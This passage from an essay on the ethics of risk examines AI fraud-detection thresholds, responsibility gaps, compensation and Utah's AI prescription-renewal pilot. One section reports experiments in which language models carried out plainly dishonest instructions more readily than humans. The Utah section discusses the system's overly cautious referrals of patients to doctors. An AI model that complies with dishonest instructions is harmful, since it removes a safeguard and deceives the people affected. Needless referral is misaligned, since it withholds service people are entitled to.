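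The ex post version can account for compensation more easily. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante version can't show that people harmed by useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If the policy was in a claimant's interest in January, it is hard to see what complaint she has if it has harmed her by December. Yet most people would think the agency owes her the late fees as well as the arrears. Paying both quickly would also make Setting B easier to justify on the ex post version, because it would reduce the worst complaint anyone could bring.

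### Victims whose fate is already settled

So far the 1% has looked like the odds in a lottery. Steuwer questions this using cases from Otsuka's *Risking life and limb* (2015). A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and the government can stop it in two ways. If it uses the first, a man in Florida will lose his leg. The second will release dust over California that will kill exactly one of the 40 million people there. The dust will kill that person because of a rare genetic condition, and nobody can identify who has it. In another version, there is no genetic condition, and a giant roulette wheel in the sky picks the Californian who dies. Otsuka would sacrifice the man's leg in both cases.

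Steuwer defends a view called objective ex ante contractualism. In the dust case, there is already someone for whom the dust means certain death, and that "doomed" person has a full complaint even though nobody knows who it is. In the wheel case, nobody is in that position until the wheel stops, so each Californian has only a tiny complaint, and those the wheel kills are merely "luckless". Steuwer would therefore allow the government to use the wheel but not the dust.

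A story from the Second World War, which may not be true, supports the distinction. Bomber crews at a Pacific base had a one-in-four chance of surviving. Their commanders could have raised this to one in two by drawing lots and sending half the crews out with extra bombs and too little fuel to return. They refused. Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as objectionable if nobody knew which planes carried the extra bombs. The pilots' ignorance would not help those in the loaded planes.

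A fixed scoring rule is much more like the dust than the wheel. It gives the same file the same score every time, so if the files are already in the agency's system, who will be wrongly stopped is already settled before the policy starts. The 1% chance reflects the agency's ignorance of who those people are. The actual chance is 100% for 9,800 honest people and zero for the other 970,200. On Steuwer's view, each of the 9,800 has a full complaint from the beginning, and the agency can't answer it by saying that she had a 99% chance of keeping her money.

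The agency could also run the agents without stopping any payments. It would then have a list of 25,800 people, 38% of them honest. Of the 11,840 who are on the list only because the agency prefers A to B, 66% would be honest. This matters even on Frick's version, where the probabilities depend on what the policy-setter can know. Frick allows doctors to give a vaccine that will fail some unidentified children if the test to identify them would cost too much. The agency can't use that excuse, because a trial run costs almost nothing. It would have to justify stopping payments to people who are more likely than not to be honest, and £4.08 would hardly be enough to justify that.

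This argument counts against Setting B too, because 14% of the people on B's list would be honest, and a 14% chance of losing the rent is a lot to accept for £12.24. But it doesn't require the agency to pay every fraudulent claim, because the agency could send everyone on the list a warning letter before stopping their money.

The agency might object that most of the year's claims haven't arrived when it chooses the threshold, so what will happen to each person isn't settled yet. Frick's own "decomposition test", proposed for medical experiments in which researchers choose people by lot and then seriously harm them, offers a reply. The lottery might be in everyone's interest beforehand, but the test requires each act, including the experiment itself, to be justifiable when someone performs it. The agency must likewise justify each day's stops when it makes them, and by then it has the files.

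Rüger thinks that Frick still gives ignorance too much weight. In his example, a villain puts 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he will shoot. He can shoot at Zeta, whose ordinary glass won't save her, or at the other 25, who will survive behind stronger glass but be slightly disfigured. Contractualists would save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, however, each hostage is, as far as you know, equally likely to be in the weak one. If disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Under Frick's version, you should therefore let him kill whoever is in the weak box, although the only change is that you can't see who it is. Rüger would adopt an amended ex post version instead.

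Rüger also doubts that the physical chances on which Steuwer's view depends exist. If they don't, the roulette wheel's victim was doomed as well, and so is everyone who will die on the roads next year. Steuwer's view would then forbid nearly as much as the ex post version. But this dispute about physics matters less for a threshold, because the results of a fixed rule are settled in the everyday sense that somebody could print a list of them.

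The agency could make the process more like a lottery. Steuwer cites John Broome's remark that someone who loses a fair lottery has a weaker complaint than someone who never had a chance. Suppose the agency stopped a random half of the claims that score between the two thresholds. Each of the 7,840 honest people in that band would have an even chance of keeping their money, and about 3,920 would lose it. The agency would catch 2,000 of the 4,000 frauds in the band. But claims with higher scores are more likely to be fraudulent, so the agency could probably catch the same number with fewer wrongful stops by choosing a threshold between A and B, although honest people who scored above it would then have no chance of keeping their money.

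### The same people every year

Suppose the same 980,000 honest people claim every year for ten years under Setting A. If the errors are independent from year to year, 9.6% of them, or about 94,000, will lose their payments at least once, and only about 4,200 will lose them more than once. If the rule instead repeats its mistakes because people's circumstances stay the same, it will stop payments to the same 1% every year. In both cases, the agency makes 98,000 wrongful stops over the ten years and has the same annual error rate.

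Someone who loses her payments ten times has a much stronger complaint than someone who loses them once, so ex post contractualists would object far more to repeated errors than to independent ones. Before the first year, Frick's version would treat the two patterns alike, because for all the agency knows, each claimant's expected number of wrongful stops over the decade is 0.1 either way. After a year, the agency can check which pattern the errors follow. If they are independent, only about 98 of the 9,800 people wrongly stopped in the second year will also have been wrongly stopped in the first, whereas nearly all of them will have been if the rule repeats its errors.

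The agency can prevent some of these repeats by recording the results of appeals. If 30% of those wrongly stopped win an appeal, it can mark their 2,940 files so that the agents don't stop the same people again for the same reason. If it doesn't mark them, it behaves like Simons's Clara, who drives over a man she can see. Even if it does, the other 6,860 people would still lose their money the next year, and they may include those least able to appeal.

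Adams (2023), in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, gives another reason to object to repeated errors. Writing about trials, Adams argues that people have a right to security, which requires more than the absence of harm. Those with power over us must also be disposed to avoid wronging us when circumstances change. A tenant whose landlord doesn't maintain the smoke detectors is insecure even if there is never a fire. A woman who has wrongly lost her benefits three years running can't plan for the fourth year, even if the agents happen to approve her claim. Adams accepts that the public also has a right to security against wrongdoers, so this right can't determine a threshold by itself.

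### A fair share of the burdens of enforcement

A woman whom the agents stop every year might complain that they judge her by what other people have done. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, examines what is right about this complaint in the case of tools such as COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. She thinks the right to be treated as an individual is a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of public law. It doesn't require decisions tailored to each person, in her view, since a decision can use a great deal of personal detail and still treat someone badly. On this view, fraud by some claimants doesn't weaken the claim of others to be spared extra burdens, even if the two groups have a lot in common.

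Jorgensen sets three conditions for using a fact about people to predict wrongdoing. The people must be able to control the fact, and to know that officials are using it. Any extra burden they can't avoid must bring those same people greater benefits. The benefits agency would struggle to meet these conditions. A claimant can correct a mistake in her declared earnings, but she can't change her age and may have no say over her working hours. And someone the agents stop every year loses far more than her share of the savings.

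Agencies often argue that publishing what they look for would help fraudsters. Jorgensen replies that this is a problem only when people can easily change the fact being checked without changing their conduct. A fraudster who learns that the agents flag claims made at night can apply in the morning. If the agents compare declared earnings with tax records, he may have to declare his earnings honestly. She thinks prediction may be more suitable for financial fraud than for street crime, partly because the people it targets tend to be well off and can put up with extra scrutiny. Benefit fraud is financial too, but the honest people who would face the scrutiny are often poor, so this reason counts against the agency.

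Sabera (2025), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, objects that Jorgensen has misunderstood the right, which Sabera takes to protect people's autonomy in making their own choices. Sabera concludes that the state shouldn't use predictions to justify punishment or policing at all, though it may use algorithms to study the causes of crime. This is less decisive against a benefits agency, which doesn't punish anyone by holding back a payment while it asks for evidence. Sabera's criticism of the control condition is more damaging. People choose their friends, but someone who grew up in a high-crime area is more likely to have friends with arrest records. Similarly, a missed appointment may look like a claimant's choice when her shifts or the buses caused it.

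### When error rates differ between groups

Similar accuracy across groups can hide an unfair distribution of errors. Jorgensen cites figures from 2018 in which COMPAS was right about 65% of Black defendants and 66% of white ones, but its false positive rate was 40% for Black defendants and 25% for white ones.

Suppose that a tenth of the agency's honest claimants belong to a minority whose members each run a 4% risk of a wrongful stop under Setting A and a 0.8% risk under Setting B. Everyone else must then run risks of about 0.67% and 0.13% for the overall rates to remain at 1% and 0.2%. Suppose also that a stop does £300 of harm, and that the agency shares its savings equally among honest claimants.

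| Compared with Setting B | Minority (98,000 people) | Everyone else (882,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk under A | 3.2 points | 0.53 points |
| Expected harm from that risk | £9.60 | £1.60 |
| Share of the extra savings | £4.08 | £4.08 |
| Overall effect of A | £5.52 loss | £2.48 gain |
| Overall effect of A with staff checks | £1.77 gain | £2.57 gain |

By Hand's test, A is better than B, because £300 is below the £510 at which the two settings break even. But each member of the minority expects to lose £5.52 from the move to A, while nobody else would lose more than £2.48 by staying with B. The strongest complaint is therefore against A, so ex ante contractualists should prefer B despite A's better total.

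Members of the minority may also object to how the agency distributes the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can reject a principle that assigns burdens by race, even if assigning them at random would burden somebody just as much, because assigning them by race is disrespectful. People could object for a similar reason if an agency scored them by nationality. If the difference arises because members of the minority more often have irregular pay, the agency hasn't singled them out in the same way. But once the agency has found the difference, leaving it in place would suggest that the agency cares less about them.

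Removing the difference is harder than finding it. Setting B cuts the minority's risk by four fifths but leaves it six times as high as everyone else's. Raising the match threshold also greatly reduced the bias in British police face searches, until the chiefs reversed the change. The agency could set a separate threshold for the minority, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, and one of them could fairly complain. Sabera notes that no risk score can satisfy every measure of fairness at once. For example, the agents might be right equally often about the people they stop in each group, yet stop a larger share of the honest people in one group.

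The last row of the table shows a better solution. It assumes that staff check every claim between the two thresholds, as in the earlier example, and make mistakes at the same rate in both groups. After paying the staff, the agency would save £2.68 million more than under Setting B, and both groups could expect to gain. The minority would still face about six times the majority's risk, but each member's risk would fall from 4% to about 1.1%. The agency could truthfully tell them that they were better off than under B.

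## The view that responsibility is divided, missing or owed without fault

Suppose an honest woman loses her benefits and asks whose mistake it was. The engineer who built the scoring system didn't choose the threshold, and the official who chose it never saw her claim. The AI agents stopped the payment, but it may make no sense to blame software. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is fully responsible for an error like this, and call this a responsibility gap. Others think several people share the responsibility, or that somebody owes her an answer and a remedy even if nobody was at fault.

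### How a gap could open

In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are normally responsible for a machine only as far as they can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave, so the maker is responsible for its defects and the operator for misusing it. A learning system works out its own rules from data and may keep changing them in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case. Matthias also pointed out that a system that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes to learn, so its errors aren't always signs of bad workmanship.

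The agency's scoring system has the same feature. If many past fraudsters had irregular earnings, an honest woman with irregular earnings will get a high score. No engineer wrote a rule against irregular earnings, and the software hasn't malfunctioned, so she can't point to a faulty line of code and ask who wrote it.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). Suppose a weapon attacks soldiers who are trying to surrender. If the programmers warned the army that this could happen, the army accepted the risk when it used the weapon. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, it seems unfair to hold the commander responsible for a choice the commander neither made nor could predict. Sparrow thought a machine could be held responsible only if it could be punished, and he doubted that anyone could punish something that can't suffer. The agency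 could retrain its agents or switch them off, but the woman would hardly feel that anyone had answered to her.

Large organisations raised similar puzzles long before machine learning. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to a decision that it's hard to identify any one person who made it. In "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), Helen Nissenbaum listed it among the obstacles to accountability for software, along with the habit of treating bugs as a fact of nature. An official who tells the woman that every system of this kind gets about 1% of honest claims wrong is treating its errors this way.

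### What the forecast changes

The argument for a responsibility gap depends on unpredictability, but the results of a tested threshold are unusually predictable. The policy-setter can't predict which honest people the agents will stop under Setting A, but she can estimate how many they will stop in a year to within a few hundred. The Tylenol poisoner couldn't have known who would die either, and nobody thinks this left a gap in responsibility for the deaths.

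The policy-setter also has the relevant kind of control. Johannes Himmelreich argued in "Responsibility for Killer Robots" (2019) that Sparrow's argument wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether their weapons do unwarranted harm. A commander who can decide whether to send the weapon has some control over what follows, even if the weapon picks its own targets. The policy-setter has more control than that, because she could spare 7,840 of the 9,800 people by moving to Setting B, and all of them by switching the agents off.

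A gap in responsibility could still arise for errors that nobody forecast. Suppose a large employer changes how it reports wages in June, and the agents wrongly stop 12,000 people over the year. Nobody chose the extra 2,200 stops in the way that the policy-setter chose the other 9,800. But an agency that checks a sample of its stops every month should notice the increase by about August, and anyone who leaves the threshold alone after that has accepted the new rate. If the agency doesn't check, the policy-setter is responsible for not checking. Such a gap should therefore be fairly small and brief.

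A person's responsibility doesn't have to shrink because others contributed too. Suppose the supplier recommended Setting A, a minister demanded savings, and the official approved the setting, and any of them could have prevented it by refusing. It would be strange if each bore only a third of the responsibility because the other two had also behaved badly. Similarly, when several wrongdoers cause one injury, courts in many countries let the victim recover full compensation from any of them and leave them to settle the shares among themselves. Committees are a harder case because if members vote eight to one for Setting A, no single member could have changed the result. Still, if that excused each of the eight, people could escape responsibility for almost anything by adding members to the committee.

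Even when the rate is foreseen, there may be nobody to blame, because even a careful choice of Setting B will cost some honest people their money. John Danaher warned in "Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap" (2016) that people who want to punish someone for a harm, and can't find a suitable person, may turn on a scapegoat. The clerk who answers the agency's phones would be an obvious target. That risk is a good reason to protect the clerk, but it doesn't show that there must be a culprit.

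### Whether a gap can be welcome

Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring argued in "The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making" (2023) that there is at least one reason to welcome responsibility gaps, which most writers on the subject treat as a problem to solve. Being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the person responsible. If a machine makes the decision and nobody is responsible for its mistakes, some people escape that burden. This counts in favour of automation where the risk of wrongdoing is high.

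To see the appeal, suppose 400 clerks reviewed the million claims and made the same 9,800 mistakes. Each would cut off about 25 honest people a year, some through carelessness or prejudice. A decent clerk might be troubled by that for a long time, but nobody has to be if the agents do the work.

Danaher made a related case in "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022). Some decisions leave people with a sense of having done wrong whatever they choose, as when a doctor must decide which of two patients gets the only ventilator. Danaher suggested that handing a few such decisions to machines might spare people that burden, though he didn't think doing so was always worthwhile.

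Munch and his co-authors offer this as only one reason among others, and it seems weak in the benefits case. It doesn't apply to the clerks' honest mistakes, because those aren't wrongdoing. The benefit also goes to the staff, while the claimants lose someone who might have had to explain the mistake. And if the policy-setter knows the error rate, automation moves the responsibility from 400 clerks to her rather than removing it. A clerk might feel less troubled, but if Setting A was a careless choice, one official is now at fault for thousands of stops.

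### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah has been testing an AI system, made by Doctronic, that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Several bodies shape the system's error rate. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the program as a first for the country. Patients answer questions online about their medicines, symptoms and side effects. If the system finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a doctor. It may not change a treatment or handle controlled drugs.

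A false positive here is a renewal that should have waited for a doctor, and a false negative is a referral the patient didn't need. The state published figures for the first five months, when Doctronic's doctors were reviewing every case. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. One doctor or the other approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The doctors called 31% of the referrals overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages come to roughly the following.

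| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Renewal recommended, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renewal recommended, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renewal recommended, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Referred to a doctor, appropriately | 193 |
| Referred to a doctor, too cautiously | 87 |

So the system sent about four people to a doctor unnecessarily for every renewal that neither doctor would approve. Erring in that direction is reasonable, since a wrong renewal can injure someone and a needless referral mostly wastes time. But the sample was small, and the doctors who reviewed the system's decisions work with the company. They also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a mistake caused by a question it didn't ask.

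Some harms wouldn't appear in the table. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in for a check-up. If the system correctly renews a man's blood pressure tablets and he skips the visit at which a doctor would have found his diabetes, the reviewers would count the renewal as a success.

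No single body chose the balance between the two errors. The state's AI office and its licensing division waived the rules against unlicensed practice and approved a list of about 190 drugs. Doctronic wrote the safety plan, proposed the drugs and runs the rules for deciding when to refer. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many of its referrals were too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that state officials called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said they weren't rushing to reduce it.

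The plan for later stages makes the choice more important. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before a pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If the system eventually handled 100,000 requests a year at the same error rates, it would grant about 2,160 renewals that neither doctor would have approved. The monthly reviews would catch 108 to 216 of them, probably after the patients had received the drugs.

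The agreement lists how often doctors agree with the system among its benchmarks, but doesn't set a pass mark. Utah did set one for another company, Legion, whose AI renews some psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91%, and its 97% after a second opinion, would both fall short if the state measured agreement in the same way. A pass mark is useful because it commits the state to a limit on disagreements before the results arrive.

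If a patient is harmed, the agreement favours the state and some doctors. Doctronic is "fully responsible" for running and monitoring the system, and must protect the AI office and the licensing division from any claims. Patients keep their right to sue the company. The division won't discipline a doctor for relying on the AI if the doctor is only the named prescriber for a renewal and has no contact with the patient.

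Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice insurance policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But in the same piece, the law professor Michelle Mello says courts haven't yet settled who is liable for errors by such systems, mostly because nobody has asked them to. In March, the company's terms of service still disclaimed liability for the system. Slides from the State of Utah list liability among the policy areas that stakeholders have asked officials to examine.

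In a letter of 20 April signed by eleven of its fourteen members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and recommended suspending the programme immediately. The board argued that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients could otherwise stay for months or years on drugs that no longer suited them. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that other medical professionals had vetted the plan, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time.

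The reply was fair about the risk at the time, but it didn't fully answer the objection, because the board was also worried about what would happen once doctors stopped checking each case. In July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In August, Fierce Healthcare found that doctors were still reviewing every case.

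By then the state had begun an independent review of the results and formed a joint working group with the board. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) had also considered whether to make the pilot depend on access to patients' existing health records. In October, outside evaluators joined the wider programme, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). The state also allowed another company's AI to write first prescriptions for acne under doctors' oversight, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on by the time of Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

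The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in about the first three months. So nobody has yet had to find out how well these arrangements work for an injured patient. Any gap in responsibility for such an injury would come mostly from people's decisions to waive a rule, disclaim a liability or leave out a pass mark, and very little from the opacity of machine learning. People could close the gap by changing those decisions. The agreement already helps by requiring Doctronic to tell patients how to complain to the state before they use the system.

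### Cheating by setting a goal

A company that tunes a system "to approve more" is giving it a general aim, and there is some evidence that people behave worse when they can direct a machine this way. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in "Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour" (2025), thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people watched die rolls, reported the results and were paid more for higher numbers, so they could earn extra by lying.

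When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways. About three quarters of those who wrote explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2", were honest. About half of those who chose the machine's training data were honest. Among those who only set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, fewer than one in six told the machine to be fully accurate.

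The people with the dial knew what profit meant in this task, but never had to write down a lie. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because they let people keep some distance from it. In further studies, people gave written instructions to human assistants and to language models. The models were much more willing than the humans to carry out plainly dishonest instructions. Warnings against cheating reduced this but usually didn't stop it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may well differ for current ones. Still, an office clerk who refuses to do something shabby is a safeguard, and an agency loses it when it replaces the clerk with software that complies.

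Not everyone who sets a threshold is like the people with the dial. They wanted false reports because false reports paid, whereas the policy-setter gains nothing from stopping honest people unless the agency counts those stops as savings. A threshold is also quite specific. An official who chooses Setting A after reading that it will wrongly stop 9,800 people has had to consider that number, much like the people who wrote rules. A minister who tells the agency to save £25 million and lets the agents decide how is much closer to the people with the dial.

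The experiments therefore offer some evidence that the danger of directing by policy comes more from not having to spell out what will happen to people than from deciding thousands of cases at once. An agency could make those effects more explicit by requiring whoever approves a threshold to sign a statement of how many honest people it will stop. Köbis and colleagues measured what people did, not how responsible they were, and nothing in the results suggests that the people who used the dial were less to blame for the lies.

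### Regret and answers without fault

Even if everyone has been careful, it would be disturbing if the official heard about the woman's rent arrears and felt only what a stranger would feel. Bernard Williams called the missing feeling agent-regret. His "Moral Luck" (1976) describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any bystander, even a passenger in the cab, because he is the one who did it. Friends will rightly tell him that he wasn't to blame, but we would think less of him if he agreed too quickly.

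The driver dearly wishes he had taken another road, whereas the official would choose Setting B again. But Williams allowed that people can regret what they did without wishing, all things considered, that they had acted otherwise. The official can be sorry that her policy cost the woman three weeks' money and still think it the best policy available.

Agent-regret is a limited guide to what an agency should do. Nobody can feel separate regret for each of 1,960 people, and an agency presumably feels nothing. An official's private unhappiness also does little for an honest claimant, but an organisation can provide something she can use.

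Maximilian Kiener's account of strict answerability is more practical. It holds that the lorry driver owes the parents an answer although he did nothing wrong. In "Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?" (2022), Kiener asked what would follow if some AI systems did leave responsibility gaps. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had proposed that a military commander should agree in advance to take the blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener rejected this, and it does seem wrong that people could make themselves blameworthy by volunteering. He argued that they can make themselves *answerable*, before or after any harm occurs, much as they can bind themselves by a promise.

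For a benefits agency, this would mean naming an official who undertakes to answer for every wrongful stop. If each answer took half an hour, the work would take 980 hours a year under Setting B, well under one full-time job, and would need about three members of staff under Setting A. The official would have to explain why the woman's claim scored above the threshold, why the agency uses that threshold, and what the agency has done to her record. If nobody can explain the score, the official should admit it, and the agency would have learned of a problem with its software.

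An agency that answers for an error without being at fault can do more than say "we were careful and it happened anyway", because its decision is still in force. When the official explains herself to the woman, the official may find that the explanation is poor, and she can change the policy before it stops the next person. A sceptic might say that an answer without fault is empty, and this objection has more force against the lorry driver, who can say little more than that the accident happened despite due care.

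### Who should pay

People whose payments are wrongly stopped need compensation as well as a reply, and the law sometimes requires it even when nobody was at fault. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship stayed tied to somebody else's dock during a violent storm because putting out to sea would have been reckless. The crew kept replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the ship damaged the dock. The Minnesota court accepted that the crew had acted prudently, but made the shipowner pay $500 because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. An agency is in a similar position if it protects public money by running a system it knows will stop payments to honest people.

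In "Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles" (2015), Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin suggested that all users of such cars could share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. Every user exposes other people to much the same risk, and the one whose car kills somebody has merely been unlucky, so sharing the cost is fairer than making that user pay everything. Making the manufacturers bear the whole cost could discourage them from developing cars that might save lives. Blaming the person in the car for not intervening makes sense only if that person could have prevented the crash, and people who aren't driving are rarely attentive enough to do so.

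The benefits agency has no users in quite this sense, but its 30 million taxpayers receive the savings. If each wrongful stop does £300 of harm beyond the arrears, full compensation under Setting B would cost £588,000 a year, or about 2p per taxpayer. The system saves each taxpayer 40p. Under Setting A, compensation would cost each of them about 10p. Taxpayers would find it hard to argue that they should keep the whole saving and leave the loss with 1,960 honest people.

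In practice, a fund would pay only the people it could identify. If 30% of those wrongly stopped appeal and win, the fund would pay out about £176,000 under Setting B, and victims who never appealed would go without the other £412,000. The agency could estimate the unpaid amount from a random audit, but it would not know whom it owed. It could set aside the full £588,000 each year and spend some of the unclaimed money on looking for those people. Otherwise the agency would gain financially whenever someone wrongly stopped was too ill or confused to appeal.

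The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends liability without fault to software, including AI systems, by treating it as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be sound.

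This would do more for a patient injured by a wrong renewal than for a claimant who had lost her benefits. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and the loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as rent arrears. The claimant would probably need a medically recognised psychological injury to bring a claim, normally against the supplier and not the agency.

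Even the patient could have trouble showing that the system was defective. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a maker could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a system that never makes a mistake. If courts accept this, a system that keeps to a reasonable published error rate may not be defective when it harms someone. Courts would not have to decide whether the maker was careful, but they would have to decide the rather similar question of whether the error rate was acceptable.

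### Whether paying for each error is enough

Suppose the agency pays the woman's arrears, her late fees and £300 for the trouble. If she lost only money and the payment comes quickly, this probably makes up for her loss, but it can't if she has already lost her flat.

Compensation can also change how an organisation thinks about the harm. In "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that when six of the ten day-care centres they studied in Haifa introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, late collections at those centres nearly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of arriving late, and stopped feeling that they were imposing on the staff. An official with a compensation budget could likewise come to think of wrongful stops as something the agency buys at £300 each.

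One problem with this is that the woman never offered to accept the harm for a price. Parents who pay the fine pay a price that the centre set, whereas the agency would be setting the price for a harm that it alone decides to cause. The woman may also want more than money. She may want the agency to admit that she did nothing dishonest, correct her record and tell her why it happened. Williams noticed that people can be willing to compensate someone without feeling any agent-regret, and a cheque sent without explanation is a good example.

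Payment therefore seems to settle liability but not answerability. An insurer can pay on behalf of an agency or a company like Doctronic, but it can't explain why the threshold was set where it was, or change it. If the agents stop the same woman's payments for the same reason next year, the agency will owe her more than a second compensation cheque, because it had her file and her complaint and didn't fix the fault.

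## Whether many small risks add up to a serious wrong

An official at the benefits agency could defend the risk that Setting B imposes on any one honest claimant, since it is only 0.2% and a claimant who loses her money can appeal. But the same setting leaves 1,960 honest people without their payments in a year, and someone who hears only that total may think the agency has done something terrible. People who think foresight is enough for responsibility hold the official responsible for all 1,960 harms, while those who ask only whether she took care judge a single choice as careless or not. To decide between these views, we need to know whether many small, acceptable risks can add up to something unacceptable.

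### Repeating an act and exposing more people

Simons thinks many small risks cannot add up to a serious wrong. He relies on two principles to argue for treating a careful tunnel-builder differently from a driver who runs a man over. The first is that repeating an act does not increase a person's fault. Suppose a surgeon performs an operation that kills one patient in a thousand, and every patient has good reason to accept the risk. After 5,000 operations she can expect to have lost five patients, but she is no more at fault than a colleague who has operated once. The second is that exposing more people to the same small risk does not increase fault either. A minister who approves a vaccine for a whole country does nothing worse than one who approves it for a town, although more people will react badly to it.

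The principle about exposing more people fits a threshold better. The surgeon decides again before each operation and could stop after any of them. The policy-setter chooses Setting A once, rather than deciding 25,800 times to stop a payment, and that choice exposes 980,000 honest people to a 1% risk. The surgeon also gets new information from each operation, and one whose last three patients have died ought to wonder whether the risk is still one in a thousand. The policy-setter has only the evidence available when she chooses, although if she leaves the setting alone after seeing the first month's results, she has in effect chosen it again.

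The word "degree" is important in both principles. Courts punish ten burglaries more heavily than one, so repeating a wrong clearly adds to something. But Simons argues that repetition doesn't turn one kind of fault into a worse kind. Ten thousand careless acts don't add up to one deliberate killing, and repeating an act that involves no fault doesn't create any.

A careless official is at fault to some degree, which raises the question of whether that fault grows with the number of people affected. Suppose one official chooses Setting A without staff checks for a district with 1,000 honest claimants, and another does the same for the whole country. Simons's principle implies that they are equally at fault. Many people would judge the national official more harshly, with some justification if she took as little care as the district official, because she had far more reason to look into the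 matter first. But if both officials studied the question properly and misjudged the harm in the same way, it is hard to see why the size of the territory should make one of them a worse wrongdoer. The national official would still be answerable to more people and have more harm to repair.

### Multiplying both sides of Hand's formula

Simons supports the principles with a short proof from Learned Hand's test of care. Under that test, leaving out a precaution is reasonable if its burden, *b*, is greater than *p* × *h*, the probability of the harm it would prevent times the size of that harm. If so, 10,000 × *b* is also greater than 10,000 × *p* × *h*. Someone who may reasonably run the risk once may therefore run it 10,000 times, or impose it on 10,000 people.

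The benefits agency's figures follow this pattern. Suppose a wrongful stop does £300 of harm. Having staff check every stop under Setting B would cost £3.43 a year for each honest claimant. It would lower each claimant's risk of a wrongful stop by 0.18 percentage points, which is worth 54p. Across all 980,000 honest claimants, this comes to £3.36 million a year to prevent about £529,000 of harm, so the agency may still leave the checks out.

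The proof can equally show that an agency is careless. Under Setting A, checking the claims that score between the two thresholds would cost £1.35 per honest claimant and prevent £2.16 of expected harm. Skipping those checks is careless whether we consider a single claimant or all of them.

But the proof assumes that both sides of the formula grow in proportion to the number of people, and the harm may grow faster. Suppose the appeals desk can settle 40 cases a week, and 30% of the people wrongly stopped appeal. Ignoring appeals from fraudsters, Setting B produces 588 appeals a year, which the desk can settle as they arrive. Setting A produces 2,940, of which the desk can settle 2,080. By the end of the year 860 people are waiting, and anyone who joins the queue then will go without money for about five months. Each wrongful stop therefore does more harm under Setting A than under Setting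 B, because there are more of them.

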